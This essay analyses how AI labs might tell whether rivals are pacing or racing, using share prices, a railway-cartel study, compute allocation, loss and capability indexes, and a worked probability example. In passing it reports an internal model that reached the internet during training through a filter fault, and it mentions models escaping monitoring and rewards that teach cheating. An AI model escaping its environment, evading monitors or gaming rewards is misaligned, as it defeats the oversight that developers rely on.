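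Joseph Newhard repeated the analysis in 2014. The company's shares rose 48% within three weeks of the American test of 1 March 1954 and returned 461% over the year.

Alchian's method worked because there were only a few candidate metals, and the answer mattered a great deal to a small company that produced little besides lithium. Some potential buyers of its shares had probably noticed unusual orders. He could also rule out a general boom in mining shares by comparing the lithium company's share price with those of companies producing the other metals.

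AI shares fell sharply after the leaders called for a slower pace on 12 September, according to Dagens PS. The fall suggests that investors took the idea seriously, but we can't tell from its size alone how much more likely they thought a slowdown had become. A 4% fall, for example, would imply a rise of 20 percentage points in that probability if investors expected a slowdown to cut the companies' value by 20%, but only 10 points if they expected a 40% cut. Investors may also have been reacting to the danger the leaders described, or to the prospect of regulation.

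Comparing companies, as Alchian did, would help separate these explanations. Anthropic's shares have traded since 19 November. A pause in training would probably hurt chip designers such as Nvidia more than Anthropic, which has customers waiting for its existing models. If Nvidia's shares fell much further than Anthropic's on news of a possible agreement, investors would probably be expecting restraint and not just reacting to frightening headlines.

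Even then, the prices would reflect a firm's private expectations only if someone who knew them traded. American regulators began punishing insider trading on the open market only in the 1960s, so a well-informed buyer of lithium shares before then faced little legal risk. Today, an employee who traded on what Anthropic's board privately expects of OpenAI could go to prison.

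## Combining the evidence and testing the verdict

A firm that visibly slows down isn't showing restraint if its reasons are unrelated to its rivals. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's internal models got onto the internet during training through a fault in the network filters. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, resumed training 11 days later, and afterwards admitted that the pause had made it less competitive, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026).

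Anthropic's recent delay is a little closer to restraint. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints his statement that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. But he didn't make the delay depend on what rivals did, so it reveals little about what Anthropic expects them to do.

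### Telling restraint from its look-alikes

| Why a firm's releases slow down | Spare compute | What the firm does if a rival slows too | Strongest internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Some, idle or moved to customers | Stays slow | Close to its public models |
| Chip shortage | None | Goes as fast as its chips allow | Close to its public models |
| Failed training run | Little, because the firm tries again | Tries again anyway | Weaker than planned |
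| Stronger model kept internal | Little | Carries on | Far ahead of its public models |

Looking for spare compute is a good test for a chip shortage, but it would miss restraint when customers are waiting, because a firm that cut back its research would rent out the freed machines the same day. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company publish how it divides its compute, perhaps every two weeks. In their illustration, a racing firm uses 66% of its compute for research to make its models more capable, while a pacing firm uses 20% for this and 51% to serve customers. They warn that a simple version of the scheme would be easy to cheat, for instance by using computers outside the reported total or by mislabelling capability research, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

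Spending data help distinguish failure from restraint. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies can spend the billions that a cutting-edge model costs, and three of them have little to show for their spending. Meta, for example, had never produced a leading general-purpose model by mid-2026. An observer who looked only at releases could mistake that record for restraint.

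The stronger model kept internal is the look-alike that matters most at present. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that between August and November, Anthropic's best Fable model on public sale gained 4.8 points on the company's own index of capability tests, while its best internal model gained 10.5. Anyone judging by the public models would have missed more than half the progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a similar experience among the evaluators at METR. From public models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. With the internal models included, Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before.

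How a firm responds to its rivals is the evidence closest to the definition of restraint, but it is easy to misread. A racing firm also responds to its rivals, by speeding up when they do, and two firms may slow down together because both are short of chips. The response is useful evidence when something slows only one firm and its rival slows too, despite being able to carry on.

### How Porter told a price war from a slump

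Economists faced much the same problem with American railways. From 1880 to 1886 the Joint Executive Committee, a then-legal cartel, set rates for carrying grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The rates sometimes collapsed, either because the railways had stopped cooperating and begun a price war or because there was less grain to carry. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly prices and tonnages to tell these causes apart.

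Slumps and price wars both lower the price, but tonnage falls in a slump and rises in a price war. Porter therefore estimated two equations together. The first explains tonnage by price, month and whether the Great Lakes were open to ships, which carried most of the grain when they could. The second explains price by tonnage, month, which railways were in the market and whether the cartel was holding.

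The method works because melting ice on the lakes took customers from the railways without directly changing the railways' costs or their attitudes to one another. In Mariuzzo and Walsh's 2013 replication, *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, open lakes reduced rail tonnage by about 35% at a given price. Porter could see how prices responded to such losses of demand. If the price fell further than demand and costs could explain, the likely cause was a price war.

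The trade press reported when members were cheating, but Porter didn't think the reports were reliable, so he treated the state of the cartel as unknown and estimated it for each week. The cartel held in 203 of the 328 weeks according to the press, and in 246 according to Porter's estimate. In Mariuzzo and Walsh's replication, the price for a given tonnage is 44% higher in cooperative weeks when those weeks are identified from the press reports, and 87% higher when they are estimated. Some of the increase from 44% to 87% comes from correcting bad reports, but some may come from the method, which classifies weeks partly by price. Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression Models*, worked out how to combine unreliable reports with prices, and still found that cooperation had broken down and prices had dropped significantly.

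Cheating may not have started the price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh trace them to unexpected movements in New York grain prices and find no sign that unusual changes in one railway's market share caused them. Ellison's *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994) also finds some support for the theory that firms punish each other after bad luck that looks like cheating. AI firms could likewise punish a rival that hadn't cheated, because a surprisingly good model might come from a clever idea the rival had while keeping to an agreed pace.

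To copy Porter's method, an analyst needs an equivalent of the ice, something that changes one firm's pace without directly affecting another's. OpenAI's faulty network filter is a fair candidate, since it had no effect on Anthropic's chips or staff. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident, but it must have done most of the work earlier, and 11 days is too short for a response to show. Anthropic's own delay is a better test. Its rivals have known about it since the prospectus came out in October, and they can use the time to get ahead or slow down as well. But Porter had six openings of the lakes to study, and a single delay could reveal only a very large response, and only to an analyst with inside information about the rivals.

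### How compute misled outsiders

Outsiders have reason to stop estimating a laboratory's pace from the amount of computing in its training runs, as they often do. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been too high, and better algorithms had improved the models more than larger runs had.

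Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier model. An analyst who believed that leading models needed more than that could have concluded that a laboratory with no run above the threshold had stopped racing. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without limiting the speed of its research or crossing the threshold in any single run. Developers could therefore comply with a pause defined by the size of training runs and continue to race.

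Compute still has some use as evidence despite the disclosure. "Most" is consistent with the largest models having used more, as a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because firms need so much of it to run experiments and produce training data. How a firm divides all its compute, which Dean and Larsen want to publish, should therefore be a better guide to its pace than the size of one run.

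Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss two weeks earlier. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed loss as a common measure for pacing, partly because it should stay informative after models become too capable for today's tests.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either and scores 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. For the same reason, a racing firm could look idle if judged by loss. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4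 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, yet OpenAI was plainly racing throughout.

He also thinks firms could manipulate loss too easily. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer trying to stay under a limit could make the figure look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last part of pretraining. It would have to sell a worse product or deceive its evaluators to look worse on a broad index of abilities. A limit on pretraining alone might also push firms toward heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

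Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add several other measures. Firms would test finished models on a broad capability index and check how well those models could escape monitoring. They would track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that work people still do. Embedded evaluators would test internal models, and a firm would wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor.

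Using several measures also shows when one of them is wrong. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but capability scores haven't sped up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Nobody has established why, and until someone does, a claim that OpenAI has sped up tenfold deserves as much suspicion as a claim that it has slowed down.

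### A combined estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Alder starts with a 30% probability that Birch would hold back. Birch then publicly endorses pacing, lets in outside evaluators and places a large compute order that it can't cancel. Alder gives each act a likelihood ratio, with ratios above 1 favouring restraint.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Alder's belief that Birch would hold back |
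|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 30% |
| Public statement | 1.1 | 32% |
| Admits evaluators | 2 | 48.5% |
| Large binding compute order | 0.8 | 43% |

The statement counts for little because a firm loses almost nothing by making it. The order counts slightly against Birch because a firm that expects to race is somewhat more likely to place one, and because the bill will make holding back more expensive. *The JEC Revisited* gives the second reason a little historical support. It contrasts the railway cartel, whose members had large debts, with a cartel of express companies, which were all creditors and had no breakdowns in the same period. The two industries differed in other ways too, so the comparison shouldn't move the ratio much.

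Alder ends at 43%, below the 47.5% it needs to hold back if it puts the danger from racing at 40%, so it races. The choice is close, though, because at 43% racing is worth 5.85 to Alder and holding back is worth 5.67. Alder would have held back if it had decided before hearing about the compute order.

Small changes to the assumptions are enough to reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Alder's belief | Belief it needs | Alder's choice |
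|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 47.5% | Race |
| Evaluators count for 1.5, not 2 | 36% | 47.5% | Race |
| Compute order counts for nothing | 48.5% | 47.5% | Hold back |
| Alder starts at 34% | 47.6% | 47.5% | Hold back |
| Alder puts the danger at 43% | 43% | 41.4% | Hold back |
| Alder puts the danger at 35% | 43% | 60% | Race |

The second row allows for correlated signals. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if one act doesn't change how much the other reveals. Once Birch has endorsed pacing, turning evaluators away would make it look foolish, even if it planned to race. Suppose that among firms that have endorsed pacing, 75% of those that would hold back admit evaluators, compared with 50% of those that would race. The ratio for admitting evaluators is then 1.5, and an analyst who uses 2 is partly counting the endorsement twice.

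The third row describes a Birch that is turning customers away and would have ordered the compute whatever it expected of Alder.

In the last two rows, the evidence about Birch is the same and only Alder's view of the danger has changed. If a public test changed Alder's view, Birch has seen the test too, and Alder should raise its starting figure of 30%. If the evidence came from Alder's own laboratory, Birch may not know about it.

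I don't see how anyone could defend a starting figure of 30% against 20% or 40%.

Those two starting points lead to 31% and 54%, on either side of the 47.5% that Alder needs, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Alder would do better to look for one more good signal than to refine the arithmetic.

### Signals staged for the watcher

Birch can do the same calculation. If it plans to race, it gains when Alder holds back, so it may admit evaluators to persuade Alder to do so. Suppose 60% of firms that would hold back admit evaluators and 30% of racers do, which gives the ratio of 2. Racers then notice that admitting evaluators reassures their rivals, and the share of racers that admit them rises to 50%. The ratio falls to 1.2, and Alder's probability that Birch will hold back ends at 31%, almost where it began. A published list of reassuring signals therefore becomes less informative as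 firms learn to use it.

AI firms already manage what their rivals learn. Amodei writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Thezvi worries that candidates may cite the practice mainly to seem a good fit, which would give the other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruiting. The effect may well be good for safety, but a rival that asks why it is losing researchers hears an answer that Anthropic encouraged.

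The six-week delay has a similar weakness. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blog still accepts that something was delayed, because the prospectus also mentions the delay, but the evidence about the reason is poor.

Other parts of Amodei's announcement would be harder to fake. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving Claude's capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic loses their capability work whether or not anyone verifies the move, though smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time. Evaluators inside the company could count the people who moved and check what they now do.

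Staging is also harder when a firm can't predict what will be examined. Dean and Larsen suggest describing perhaps 30 projects that a firm classes as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. A firm can make a few chosen projects look convincing more easily than it can all of them.

Comparing a firm's public statements with its messages to other audiences can also help. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Three days later, Infobae reports, Brockman told staff in a memo that revenue was becoming the company's "north star". The two messages don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI could earn more by selling the models it already has. But the memo is probably the better guide to what staff will work on, unless Brockman expected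 it to leak.

### How intelligence services fared

Governments have tried to read rivals' intentions for much longer, with mixed results. In *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), Alexander George studied American analysts who had inferred the Nazi leadership's plans and expectations from German broadcasts during the Second World War. When he checked their inferences against German records captured later, many were right. The successful analysts asked what situation would make the propagandists say this, to this audience, at this moment, rather than whether the broadcast was true. A government that needs its own people's trust is reluctant to promise them a victory it doesn't expect, so analysts could learn a lot when such a promise suddenly disappeared.

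The same question works for a company's filings and recruiting pitches, where a dropped claim may reveal more than a new one. But AI executives post when they choose, whereas Germany's propaganda was centrally directed and the analysts heard it every day for years.

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) is less encouraging. It covers British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and Reagan administrations' judgements of the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and on evidence that fitted what they already believed, while intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they were set up to count. Neither habit was reliable. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped him see that Soviet intentions were changing while intelligence agencies were still focused on the Soviet arsenal, but Neville Chamberlain's personal impression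 of Hitler misled him.

AI has both kinds of observer. The chief executives know each other and may trust their impressions too much, while outside analysts count chips because chips can be counted. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian finds some of these errors in American views of China, where people treat Chinese ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities and single examples as the whole picture. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer, so no evidence about the size of the lead could have changed their minds.

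### Findings that should overturn a verdict

An analyst can avoid that trap by writing down in advance what would change the verdict. If the verdict is that a rival would race, it should give way to findings such as these:

- The rival slows down after another firm stops for a reason of its own, and has the compute to carry on.
- Audited reports show the rival moving much of its compute out of capability research for several months, and evaluators find no stronger model inside.
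- Private messages written before any public announcement show its leaders planning to hold back if others did.

A verdict that the rival is showing restraint should fall if:

- Evaluators find an undisclosed model far ahead of its public ones, or training runs on computers outside its reported total.
- Its pace recovers as soon as a delayed shipment of chips arrives.
- It restarts a delayed run before meeting the standard it gave as the reason for the delay.

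Either verdict needs revising if several signals turn out to have the same cause, or if the firm making the judgement changes its mind about the danger.

Anthropic may face the last test for restraint as early as January. Amodei has said the company will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. If it starts training on time, outsiders will learn little unless the evaluators say whether the security work was finished.
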